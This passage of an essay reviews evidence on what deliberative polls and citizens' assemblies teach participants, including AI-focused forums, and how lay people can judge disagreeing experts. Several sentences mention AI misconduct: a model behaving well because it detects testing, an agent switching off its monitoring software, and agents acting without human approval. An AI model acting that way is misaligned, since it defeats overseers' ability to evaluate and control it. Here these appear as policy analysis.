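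Guessing also distorts the scores. If 20% of people know the answer to a true-or-false question and everyone else guesses, about 60% will get it right. If the event raises the share who know the answer from 20% to 40%, about 70% will get it right, so a 20-point gain in knowledge appears as a 10-point gain in scores. Guessing can exaggerate learning too, because someone who answered "don't know" the first time may be more willing to guess the second time and score better without having learned anything.

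### A weekend on crime

*Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) describes the first deliberative poll, in which 301 British voters spent a weekend in Manchester in April 1994 discussing what to do about rising crime. Interviewers had questioned 869 people drawn at random from the electoral register and invited them all to the event, offering a hotel room and £50. Those who came spent five and a half hours in small groups, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning MPs from the three main parties.

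Participants learned a good deal about crime and punishment. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more prisoners serving life than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Correct answers to a question about jury trials rose by ten points, but the share who knew that British courts could no longer sentence a murderer to death fell from 85% to 80%. The average share of correct answers across these four questions rose from 53% to 71%. On three questions about British politics in general, the average went from 50% to 49%.

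The Manchester poll had no control group, which is a serious gap. The politics questions partly make up for it, since people who had only become more willing to guess should have done better on those too. News coverage could still have taught the whole country about crime in the meantime, but Luskin and colleagues saw nothing obvious in the media, and 38 points in a few weeks would be a large rise for news coverage to cause.

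Opinions also changed, with a statistically significant shift in the average answer to 35 of 52 questions about crime policy and the causes of crime. On a five-point scale, agreement with sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, while support for the death penalty did not change. Learning about Britain's crowded prisons could easily make someone less keen on filling them. But the two facts that participants learned best are also the ones that an opponent of prison would choose to mention. Someone could have learned both and missed everything said on the other side, and the quiz would not have detected this.

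Another objection is that the questions were too easy. Luskin and colleagues admit that a person with a perfect score might know only a small fraction of the subject. That person's score also can't rise, although psychologists find that well-informed people tend to learn fastest. The researchers therefore used the final score as a stand-in for learning. On four of five topics, participants with higher final scores had changed their opinions more, in the same direction as the whole group. But final scores also reflect prior knowledge and skill at quizzes, so the result fits the idea that learning changed people's minds but doesn't prove it.

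Self-selection is harder to dismiss, since about two-thirds of the people invited did not attend. Those who came resembled the rest on most of 102 characteristics and opinions, but on five of the eight quiz questions they were already 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer. Luskin and colleagues reply that a better-informed group has less room to improve, so the measured gain is probably too small. But people who accept such an invitation may also be keener to learn than people who refuse. If so, the poll overstates what a typical voter would gain from the weekend.

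The opinion changes in Manchester were fairly typical of later events. *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, a summary by Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, cites Fishkin's finding that 72% of 58 measures of policy opinion changed significantly across nine national deliberative polls. It also describes an Australian poll, held around the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, in which participants learned a lot, which appeared to drive their change of opinion.

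### Information or discussion

A before-and-after quiz can't show whether participants learned from the briefing booklet, from talking at home in the weeks before the event, from the expert panels or from the small groups. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment designed to find out, held in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. In it, 133 people from the city and surrounding towns discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. A lottery decided which half discussed the airport first, and everyone took the quiz again before switching topics. By then, everyone had received the same booklet and had the same time to talk at home. The table shows the gains at that point, in percentage points.

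| Topic discussed first | Gain on airport questions | Gain on revenue-sharing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| Revenue sharing | 8.8 | 40.4 |

Both groups had learned something about both topics, presumably from the booklet and from conversations at home. Discussing revenue sharing added about 34 points to knowledge of that topic, while discussing the airport added only about seven. After the groups switched topics, each made significant gains only on its new one. Across all eight questions, the share of correct answers rose from 36.8% before the event to 59.1% at the end.

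Opinions followed the same pattern. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who had just discussed revenue sharing moved 0.31 towards voluntary sharing and away from local control, while those who had discussed the airport hardly moved on that question. On the airport, the two groups didn't differ reliably. Farrar and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds about the airport, since the main local newspaper had mentioned it in 74 articles over the previous year and revenue sharing in only seven. Each topic had very few questions, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the sessions taught people something.

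Frontier AI resembles both topics. Almost everyone has heard of it, but few people will have read much about what outside evaluators do or how a limit on computing power would work. If the New Haven explanation is right, a panel should learn most, and change its mind most, on specific questions like these.

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, ran a larger experiment in Tanzania, which had recently discovered natural gas worth roughly fifteen times its annual economic output. Interviewers asked 2,001 adults what the country should do with the gas. A lottery picked some of them to watch a half-hour video on the options, and picked 401 of those viewers to spend two days in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, discussing the options in small groups and questioning experts. Of the 401, 370 came. The researchers compared everyone they had invited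 with the control group, whether or not they came, so keenness to attend could not produce the result. This answers the self-selection objection much better than was possible in Manchester.

The video alone raised scores on a quiz about the gas by 0.13 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores differ, and the video with the two-day event raised them by 0.33. These gains would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th and 63rd percentiles, respectively. Sandefur and colleagues describe the two gains as statistically indistinguishable. That seems too cautious, because the gap between them is about two and a half times its likely margin of error, on a rough calculation from their published figures.

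The difference in opinions was clearer. People who went to Dar es Salaam became more favourable to exporting the gas, by 0.27 standard deviations, and less favourable to handing out the proceeds in cash, by 0.29. They still wanted to spend the money soon instead of saving it. The average opinions of people who only watched the video didn't change significantly on any of the five policy topics. Richer and poorer participants gained about the same amount of knowledge, as did those who knew more or less about politics beforehand, although Tanzanian policymakers had privately doubted that subsistence farmers could discuss gas policy meaningfully.

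Neither experiment fully separates the effects of discussion from those of information, because the sessions in both countries included expert panels as well as small groups. Neither had a comparison group that received the same information and had to think hard about it alone. Some of the benefit may come from concentrating for two days, which a person could do at home with a good booklet. If so, assemblies would still work, but a cheaper method might work nearly as well.

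### What a higher score shows

These gains are good evidence that ordinary people can learn an unfamiliar policy subject in a few days, but much weaker evidence that they can judge it well. Most questions in the Tanzanian quiz were about where and when companies had found the gas and roughly how much money it would bring in. Someone could answer all of them correctly without understanding why spending a windfall too quickly might harm the rest of the economy. Similarly, a member of an AI panel might learn that evaluators test models before release without realizing that a model might behave well because it has detected that it is being tested.

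Organisers also tend to write a quiz around their own briefing, so a member who uncritically accepted a one-sided briefing would get an excellent score. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a panel that can't answer basic questions after three weekends has probably not understood the subject. Organisers could improve the quiz by, for example, asking members to apply what they had learned to a case that the briefing didn't cover.

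Researchers also often can't explain why opinions change. In 2009, about 350 people from across the European Union met in Brussels for EuroPolis, a deliberative poll on immigration and climate change. The political scientist David Sanders found that participants' views changed compared with those of a control group. He tested five possible explanations, including gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussion and pressure to conform, but none was satisfactory. Participants may have had good reasons that his measures missed, or they may have changed their minds for poor reasons.

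Research on how participation affects people's attitudes is more reassuring. Theuwis, Van Ham and Jacobs (2024) analysed 100 studies of citizens' panels and similar schemes and found consistent shifts towards more democratic attitudes. But people can leave an event with more faith in democracy without having reasoned well about its subject.

### Scoring what people say

The best-known direct measure of reasoning is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steiner, Bächtiger and two colleagues published in 2004 and first used on parliamentary debates. Trained coders read a transcript and score each speech on several scales. One scale rates how well speakers justify their claims. A participant who says only "we should slow down AI" gets the lowest score. Adding "because the testers need more time" raises the score, and explaining how the extra time would reduce a particular danger raises it further.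 Other scales rate whether speakers appeal to the common good or only to their own group's interests, and whether they ignore, dismiss or seriously consider what others have said.

In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) applied an updated version of the index to the Brussels discussions. They found that some participants scored highly on every standard, so the ideal deliberator of political theory does exist among ordinary citizens. Participants also changed their opinions more often when people in the discussion gave reasons. This conflicts somewhat with Sanders, who could not explain the changes by the quality of discussion. Neither result should be given much weight, since both come from a single event.

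Bächtiger and Lindell, in *"Benchmarking" Deliberative Quality across Sites*, point out that researchers have never agreed on a threshold that separates high from low quality, and propose using a best-practice case as a benchmark. Without an agreed standard, a sceptic can call almost any score too low and a supporter can call it encouraging. The index also measures how people argue, so a carefully reasoned speech based on a false claim can score higher than a blunt statement of the truth.

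Gerber and colleagues found that working-class participants were less likely to contribute to high-quality discussion. This supports a long-standing objection that confident, educated people dominate such events. Lupia and Norton warned in a 2017 paper that "inequality is always in the room." Part of the gap, though not necessarily all of it, may come from how quality is measured, since someone who makes a point by telling a story about work may get less credit than someone who lists reasons.

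The Tanzanian experiment partly addresses this concern. Because a lottery had assigned people to groups, Sandefur and colleagues could check whether members moved towards the views of the men, richer people or educated people in their group. They found no sign of this, or of members moving towards their facilitators' opinions. However, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong influence. Participants in a deliberative poll also record their opinions privately, so a quiet member's answer counts as much as a talkative one's. In a citizens' assembly, the people who talk most have more chance to shape the joint report. In either format, if a nurse knows how a hospital would cope without its AI systems but never mentions it, the other members can't use that knowledge.

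Facilitators try to even out participation by inviting quiet members to speak. Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls does some of this automatically, by limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting people who haven't spoken. This can equalize speaking time, but some people can put an argument together in 45 seconds more easily than others.

### Do people's choices fit their reasons?

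A person can argue well and then vote for something that doesn't follow from the argument. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index to study whether people's preferences fit their reasons. Before and after deliberating, participants rate a list of statements about the issue, such as "nobody could reverse a loss of control" or "safety tests are unreliable", and rank the policy options.

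The researchers then calculate two correlations for each pair of participants, one for how similarly they rated the statements and one for how similarly they ranked the options. A correlation of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete opposition. If reasons guide choices, the more similarly two people see the issue, the more similar their preferred policies should be.

Suppose two members of an AI panel rate the statements similarly, with a correlation of 0.8, and rank the policy options similarly, with a correlation of 0.7. The gap is only 0.1, so their preferences fit their reasons. Another pair also has a correlation of 0.8 on the statements but −0.2 on the options, because one ranks a pause in training first and the other ranks it last. Their gap is 1.0. Perhaps one of them cares about something missing from the list of statements, or has never worked out what their own views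 imply. The index is higher when the gaps are small across all the pairs. A group can score well without reaching a consensus, because two people who disagree about both the reasons and the policies are also consistent.

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the index for 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority. The size of the rise depended largely on group building, which is time spent at the start establishing how members will work together. Group building helped most when the subject was complex.

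They also found that when a subject was very complex, planning for the forum to have a direct effect on policy could make reasoning worse. This complicates the argument that members of a small panel have a good reason to study because their votes count. Influence may make people work harder, but it may also lead them to campaign for a favoured option before they understand the others. Landemore and Tang want an assembly to have real influence over frontier AI, a very complex subject, so their assembly could have the same problem. They could reasonably respond by spending the first weekend on group building, though that would lengthen a process critics already consider too slow.

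A panel could score very well on the index even if all its members believed the same false briefing, because their preferences would fit their mistaken reasons. This limits the index as a test of competence, but the index can still detect a failure that a quiz would miss, in which members know the facts but choose a policy that has little to do with them.

### Does discussion push groups to extremes?

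Sunstein predicted in 2002 that deliberation would move a group further in whatever direction its members already leaned, an effect known as group polarization. If four members of a group of five mildly favour banning powerful AI models at first, they will hear more arguments for a ban than against one, and some may agree just to fit in. By the end, the group may strongly favour a ban.

The Manchester poll allowed a direct test of polarization, because twenty small groups each discussed five topics. Luskin and colleagues found that in 51 of these 100 cases, a group's average opinion moved further from the overall average, in the direction it already leaned. Opinions within a group became more alike in 53 cases. If polarization were the rule, both figures should have been much higher. The test may slightly understate polarization, because a group that starts with an unusual average partly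 by chance will tend to drift back towards the middle anyway.

The figures also differed sharply by topic. When the researchers measured from the midpoint of the scale, all twenty groups moved further in the direction they already leaned on the social causes of crime, such as poor discipline in schools, but none did on police powers. Participants had started out on the favourable side of both topics, so a shared starting opinion didn't determine which way a group would move. An AI panel chosen by lot would probably begin with a majority in favour of stricter regulation, and on this evidence, deliberation might leave it more convinced or less convinced.

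A later American experiment supports the same conclusion. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, randomly assigned people to small groups to distinguish members persuading each other from groups becoming more extreme, and found persuasion. At America in One Room, an event that brought together 523 registered voters, the most divisive proposals generally lost support. Levine reports in *the "America in One Room" experiment* that right-wing proposals typically lost support among Republicans and left-wing ones among Democrats.

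Sunstein's prediction may still be right about ordinary political talk. *Deliberative Distortions?* treats deliberation as a matter of degree and argues that most everyday discussion involves little of it, because people seldom weigh arguments seriously and have little knowledge to share. Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are both designed to do better. But assembly members, unlike poll participants, have to agree on a text, which gives them more reason to give way to the majority, so the evidence from polls only partly applies to assemblies.

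A test for polarization also can't detect a push that affects every group equally. In 2021 nearly 1,000 Americans discussed climate and energy policy online, and their views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. Republicans and Democrats mostly moved in the same direction, so the parties didn't polarize, but a biased briefing could also have produced that result. Democrats also came to view nuclear power more favourably, which makes simple bias less likely.

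### How long the learning lasts

There is little evidence on how much participants remember after the event. The New Haven researchers gave their last quiz at the end of the weekend. In Tanzania, interviewers telephoned people weeks later, so the gains there lasted at least that long. In Manchester, Luskin and colleagues interviewed participants again about ten months later and found that their general political knowledge, which had not improved over the weekend, had risen significantly. The event may have made people more interested in the news. But they were also answering the same questions for the third time, and there was no control group to show how much of the improvement came from practice.

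Forgetting matters less for an assembly than for a school, because members write their recommendations soon after learning the material. It would matter more if organisers recalled the same people months later, for instance to judge whether officials had exceeded their emergency powers during an AI incident. Those members would need another briefing anyway, because the models would have changed.

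## What participants learned in deliberations about AI

The experiments on crime, airports and natural gas are encouraging, but AI may be harder to teach. Researchers have held several deliberations on AI itself since 2022. These provide less evidence about what participants learned than their size suggests, because the organisers usually recorded opinions in detail and knowledge briefly or not at all. Nearly all of them also covered chatbots, software agents or automated decisions, which people meet in ordinary life, rather than catastrophic risk.

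### A weekend on chatbots

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend online discussing how AI chatbots should behave. Meta ran the event, its second Community Forum, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) treats it as four separate deliberative polls, because each country had its own sample and discussions.

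The polling firm YouGov first interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in online panels. About a third were interested in the event, and the organisers invited 3,974 of them and set aside 1,502 as controls, who received no briefing. Of those invited, 39% took part, and 1,108 controls answered the second survey. Because the controls had also shown interest, they are a better comparison than people who decline an invitation, but the participants had shown more commitment by turning up. In Germany the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 policy proposals before the event, though in all but one case by less than a point on a 0 to 10 scale.

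An advisory committee vetted the briefing, which set out proposals with arguments for and against each. Participants discussed the proposals in 166 small groups, according to CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the Stanford centre that houses the lab. Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts with competing views. Participants took a five-question quiz before and after the weekend, and the briefing contained all the answers. The table shows the percentage who answered each question correctly before and after.

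| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of using chatbots | 39.8 → 45.2 | 40.2 → 45.1 | 59.8 → 63.0 | 69.1 → 76.0 |
| Challenges of using them | 23.1 → 26.3 | 30.8 → 43.4 | 33.4 → 46.6 | 51.2 → 63.4 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
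| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |

Participants in every country gained most on hallucinations, which are false information that a chatbot presents as fact. Average scores across the five questions rose by about 11 points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and 4 in Brazil. But after a weekend on chatbots, American participants still got only half the answers right on average, and about three in eight could pick out an accurate definition of how a chatbot works. The marking may have been strict, since some questions offered several partly correct answers. However, the subject was also fairly familiar to the American participants, about 60% of whom had already used ChatGPT or something similar. More than two years later, Pew found that about half of Americans did not use chatbots.

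Chang and colleagues publish the controls' opinions but not their quiz scores, so readers can't subtract what participants would have learned anyway. That adjustment made a large difference to the results on opinions. Among American participants, the average rating of 16 of the 36 proposals changed significantly over the weekend, but only four of those changes were still significant after the researchers subtracted the changes among the controls. That is partly because comparing two groups adds noise, and the quiz gains wouldn't necessarily shrink as much. But AI was constantly in the news in October 2023, and the first quiz may have prompted people to look things up.

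The gains have two other possible explanations. On the questions with one correct answer, scores rose most where fewer people chose "Don't know" the second time. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that participants gained new knowledge rather than corrected false beliefs, but participants may equally have become more willing to guess. The share who had used a chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, so some of the learning may have come from trying one at home. That would still be a benefit of the event, but people can only learn this way about AI they can try.

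The Germans learned most and the Brazilians least, although the Germans were the oldest group and used chatbots least, while the Brazilians were the youngest and used them most. Frequent chatbot use evidently doesn't make people quick to learn how chatbots work, but the four samples differed in too many other ways to say more. Chang and colleagues compare opinions by sex, age, education and chatbot use but do not break down the quiz scores this way, so it is unclear whether less educated participants kept up with the others, as they did in Tanzania.

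### Changing one's mind for a reason

The best evidence that participants in the 2023 forum understood the issues is how their opinions changed. They rated three versions of a practice in which a chatbot uses someone's past conversations to serve them better. In the first, the user is not told; in the second, the user is told; and in the third, the user is told and can delete the history. In Brazil, Spain and the United States, support for the first version fell and support for the third rose, both significantly compared with the controls. German opinion moved in the same directions, but by too little to rule out chance.

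These participants seem to have noticed which feature of the proposal mattered. If they had only become fonder of AI, or more nervous about it, both ratings would have moved the same way. They may have learned about the feature from the briefing, which presented proposals as trade-offs, but they still had to apply it.

Chang and colleagues report mostly ratings and leave participants' arguments to later reports. The ratings alone don't distinguish a participant who worked out what a company could do with a stored conversation from one who simply liked the word "delete."

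### Feeling better informed

A Norwegian poll compared the knowledge of participants and controls, but it asked people how much they thought they knew. The poll, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), asked whether officials should use AI for three kinds of decision: where to settle refugees, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. According to the study's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), the researchers drew a random sample of 24,001 people and recruited 207, of whom 118 deliberated at one of two events in 2022 and 89 were controls. About 61% of those recruited had higher education, compared with 36% of the people who didn't take part.

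Participants read information material, talked in small groups and voted on which questions to put to the experts. Before and after, they rated their own knowledge on a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (none). Their average for AI improved from 3.61 to 3.22, while the control group's barely changed, from 3.85 to 3.84. The difference between these changes is a gain of 0.38, equivalent to about four in ten participants improving by one step. Gains were slightly larger for knowledge of how the authorities currently settle refugees (0.52) and choose people on sick leave for meetings (0.48).

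Because there was a control group, we can be fairly confident that the day made people feel better informed, but it's less clear whether they were. Self-ratings also rose across the Norwegian population between 2021 and 2023, which Arnesen and colleagues attribute to the publicity around ChatGPT, and people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. A good briefing might even lower someone's rating by showing them how much they didn't know.

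Support for using AI in decisions about refugees, sick leave and parole rose by between 0.85 and 1.0 points on a seven-point scale, relative to the controls. Arnesen and colleagues offer this as experimental evidence that knowledge and support are linked. The experiment shows that the event raised both, but not that the knowledge produced the support, since participants also spent a pleasant day with experts who work on the subject. If participants had learned to tell good uses from bad ones, I would expect their support to have changed by different amounts across the three uses.

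Support rose by almost the same amount for all three uses. Parole was the least popular use both before and after the event. The event seems to have made participants warmer towards government AI in general. The researchers will share transcripts on request, so someone could still check what reasons participants gave.

### Agents and a state law

Stanford's lab has since run three more polls on AI, and its public summaries of them report opinions or topics but no quiz scores.

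In October 2024, Meta's third forum brought together nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with a control group of 1,033, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants discussed AI agents, particularly how far an agent should act without prompting and adapt to its user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that they supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what the agent keeps. This resembles the 2023 result. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues.

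Drop-outs are a problem for polls like these. In a national deliberation described in Serban's *Deliberating AI in India*, 271 of the 570 people in the participant and control groups completed the survey afterwards. If the people who find a subject hardest are the most likely to drop out, the final survey will overstate how competent a typical citizen would be.

The poll on Colorado's AI law, held in October 2025, is the only one of these events about a statute. The law covers predictive systems that help make decisions such as who gets a job or a home, and does not cover generative AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls nationally, and 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado. Participants considered the legal duties of the companies that build these systems and of those that use them, a distinction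 that would also matter for frontier models.

The Colorado group was too small to show much about learning. On a question that about half of people can answer, final scores in groups of 52 and 67 have to differ by about 18 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, compared with about nine points for the national groups. Average gains in the 2023 forum were between 4 and 11 points, so a quiz in Colorado could easily have missed gains of that size.

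The industry-wide forum of November 2025 came closest to frontier risk because its subject was how much AI agents should do by themselves. It involved 503 people in India and the United States, and six companies took part: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks and cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks with safeguards, such as the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

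Participants reasoned sensibly about risk. They distinguished tasks by how bad a mistake would be, and chose a safeguard that acts before the mistake becomes final. But a careful person would reason the same way about lending someone a credit card, so this is weak evidence of how much they had learned about AI. The lab concluded from the discussions that the public needs to better understand agents and what they can do.

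### Four days in Switzerland

Unlike the other events, which were deliberative polls, the event held in November 2025 by the University of Geneva and the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, was a citizens' assembly. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a detailed account of who came, what they heard and what they wrote, but describes no knowledge test or control group.

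The organisers sent a survey to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 replies, and 177 respondents were willing to give up two weekends. A weighted lottery picked 40 of them. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew too little about AI, which would be a serious problem for an assembly meant to show what ordinary people can do. The lottery partly corrected the overrepresentation of people with a university-level education, who made up about 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final 40.

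On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL centre, explained the history of AI, how it works, the data, computing power and energy it requires, and Swiss AI projects. Two members of parliament then discussed regulation and data security. Salathé and Olga Baranova of CH++, a Swiss technology policy organisation, spoke on the second day. By the end of the first weekend the participants had sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the third day they cut these to five and set objectives for each, and on the fourth they wrote the proposals.

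In an exit survey, 39 members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11. This rating may not reflect bias in the choice of topics, because people notice a speaker who pushes an opinion more easily than a topic that nobody raised. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, though without controls it is hard to know how much of the change came from the assembly.

The proposals themselves are some evidence of understanding. One would create a label guaranteeing that a work is of human origin, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature. Labelling human work is a clever approach, since people who pass off AI output as their own have no reason to label it. But a digital signature can't guarantee human origin. It can show who vouched for a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a person can sign an essay that a chatbot wrote. The members understood the problem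 better than the remedy, which is roughly what the division-of-labour view would predict, and an engineer could have quickly pointed out the flaw.

In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were that concerned about jobs. The members wrote proposals on jobs, education, copyright, cybercrime and the role of the state, but none on uncontrollable AI. The closest they came was asking in the preamble for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. They may have thought Switzerland could do little about models built abroad, and the list of topics in Salathé's introduction does not include loss of control. Whatever the reason, an assembly with an open remit on AI may spend four days without reaching frontier risk.

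### Who paid and who chose the questions

Companies commissioned a good deal of this work. The Living Library, a website about governance research, summarises a paper by Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr on deliberative projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company that pays for a deliberation has an interest in the result and can influence it without changing participants' answers.

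A sponsor can most easily influence a forum's findings through the agenda. Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum, and all twelve topics concerned how chatbots should behave, from the sources they use to whether people may have romantic relationships with them. Participants were not asked whether a company should release a more powerful model. After the 2024 forum on personalised agents, Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concluded that the public in the participating countries broadly supports a vision for personalised AI, then described a future of "personal superintelligence". Meta does mention that participants attached conditions about transparency and control, but a forum on how to personalise a product is unlikely to reveal that people would rather not have it.

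Another concern is the overlap between the people who vetted the briefings and the experts who answered questions. In 2023 the vetting committee also provided many of the experts. In the 2025 industry-wide forum, academics and civil-society groups vetted the briefing, and some of them served on the expert panels. These are respectable outsiders, and they are a better choice than a company's own staff to explain AI. But if they overlooked something in the briefing, they were unlikely to raise it on the panel. In a policy brief, Arnesen asks organisers to present balanced material and involve diverse experts. Having different people check the briefing and answer the questions would help with both.

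Company money does not fully explain the favourable opinions. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in all four countries in 2023. But Norwegian participants also became more supportive in a study that the Research Council of Norway funded, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from NORCE, the research centre that hosted the study. So did members of a Swiss assembly that EPFL's centre and a foundation paid for. All of these events concentrated on uses of AI with visible everyday benefits, which may explain the pattern better than who paid.

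Universities have interests as well. The Swiss members asked for lasting public funding for AI research, citing EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss AI model, as examples. They had met for four days in EPFL's building, where an EPFL professor described Swiss initiatives. The funding may be a good idea, but the recommendation can't count as independent support for it, because the assembly's host would benefit.

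Meta said it would publish more about how it uses the results of its forums and support independent researchers who want to study the data. Those researchers could, for example, compare quiz gains by education, which the published report does not do.

### From chatbots to frontier risk

The 2023 quiz is probably the best guide to what a panel on frontier AI would know at the start and how fast it would learn. Participants learned the term "hallucination" easily, perhaps because many users have seen one. Training data was much harder, and even after the weekend only 21% to 41% of participants, depending on the country, knew what kind of data language models learn from. A person who doesn't know what training is will struggle to follow the worry that AI systems are helping to build their successors. A panel on frontier risk would need to learn about training first, and judging by these figures,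 a weekend online is not long enough.

The other big difference is that people in these forums could compare what the experts told them about chatbots with their own experience, and many tried one between the surveys. Nobody can do the same with a permanent loss of control over AI. To give members something concrete to reason about, organisers could show them a recorded safety test in which an agent does something its instructions forbid, and let them question the evaluators who ran it. However, one vivid recording could also make the danger seem more certain than it is.

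The principle that a person should approve an agent's action before it becomes final seems likely to transfer, since it doesn't depend on any model's details. But it works only if the agent stops to ask, and agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might not. A panel that endorsed human approval for AI agents would have made a good value judgment but chosen an incomplete safeguard, much like the Swiss members with their signature. An organiser could easily test whether members grasp this by describing an agent that has found a way to act without approval, asking members what they would now change, and putting the same question to the controls.

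## Whether participants weigh expert testimony or only follow it

By the last weekend, most of what the members of an AI panel know about the subject will have come from experts the organisers invited. If members simply believe those experts, their verdict will repeat what the experts already thought, and a government could have asked the experts directly. *Reactions to experts in deliberative democracy*, a study of Ireland's citizens' assembly of 2016 to 2018, raises both this worry and the opposite one, that members might ignore the experts and rely on the opinions they arrived with, which would make inviting experts pointless.

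A competent panel would weigh the testimony and accept only some of it. The difficulty is that people usually need expertise to judge expertise.

### A novice and two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. Novices can't check the experts' claims against their own opinions, because they have none on the subject or don't trust the ones they have. Goldman still thought the philosopher John Hardwig was too pessimistic in concluding that lay people's trust in experts is necessarily blind. Jurors who hear two eyewitnesses contradict each other didn't see the crime themselves, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that might help novices judge experts in a similar way: the experts' arguments, agreement from other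 experts, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records.

Suppose a citizens' panel on AI hears from two researchers, Ruiz and Lund. Ruiz thinks a company could well lose control of an AI system permanently within ten years, and Lund thinks this is very unlikely. Ruiz describes a test in which an agent switched off the software that was monitoring it. Lund replies that the evaluators had practically told it to. Panel members can't tell who is right without knowing how such tests work, but they can notice whether Ruiz has an answer. Goldman thinks that if one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and the other never replies, this is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth replies, which may only show that a witness has practised.

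Panel members can press the experts on a point and invite them back the following weekend. But arguments are fairly weak evidence about loss of control, because much of the dispute is about systems that nobody has built. Lund can answer one hypothetical with another, and no demonstration will show which is more realistic.

Members might instead count how many researchers agree with each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show why this can mislead. Suppose Ruiz is twice as likely to give her warning if the danger is real as if it isn't, and members start at even odds. Her warning should move them to odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. If an equally reliable colleague independently reached the same view, the odds would rise to 4 to 1, or 80%. But colleagues who repeat whatever Ruiz says would leave the odds at 2 to 1, however many of them there were. A colleague who would agree with Ruiz 80%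 of the time if she were right and 60% if she were wrong would raise the odds only to about 2.7 to 1, or 73%.

Many AI researchers have read the same work and share employers, so their opinions may be only partly independent. Participants can ask the experts who support each witness whether they ran their own tests or looked for flaws in the witness's. Goldman thinks a novice may be right to trust a view that almost every expert shares, provided the experts are partly independent. He sees little reason to side with the larger group when experts divide more evenly, as they do over loss of control.

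He treats credentials as another form of agreement, since a university that awards a doctorate certifies that the student has mastered what the field considers basic. Credentials would help a panel exclude a charlatan, but they wouldn't help it choose between Ruiz and Lund if both are professors of computer science. A doctorate in machine learning also doesn't certify that its holder knows how a much more capable system would behave.

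Interests are easier for lay people to investigate. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If Lund owned shares in an AI company and Ruiz had no stake, members would have a good reason to trust Ruiz more. But Ruiz may run an institute whose donors give because they fear AI, and a company can also gain from warnings that make its products sound powerful. Members may therefore learn that both witnesses have interests without learning which witness's judgment those interests have distorted more. Guerrero (2016) considers what a lay person should do when all the experts may be biased or have interests, and suggests that we are often in this situation.

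Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people in 2000 could have worked out whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right can prove her expertise to people who know no astronomy. Ruiz can't prove hers with her main prediction, because if it came true it would be too late to use the result. But members can ask what she and Lund said in 2023 about the agents of 2026, and whether either expected anything like the Hugging Face incident. Good answers would show who had understood the technology's progress, though not who was right about whether a company could regain control of a system after losing it.

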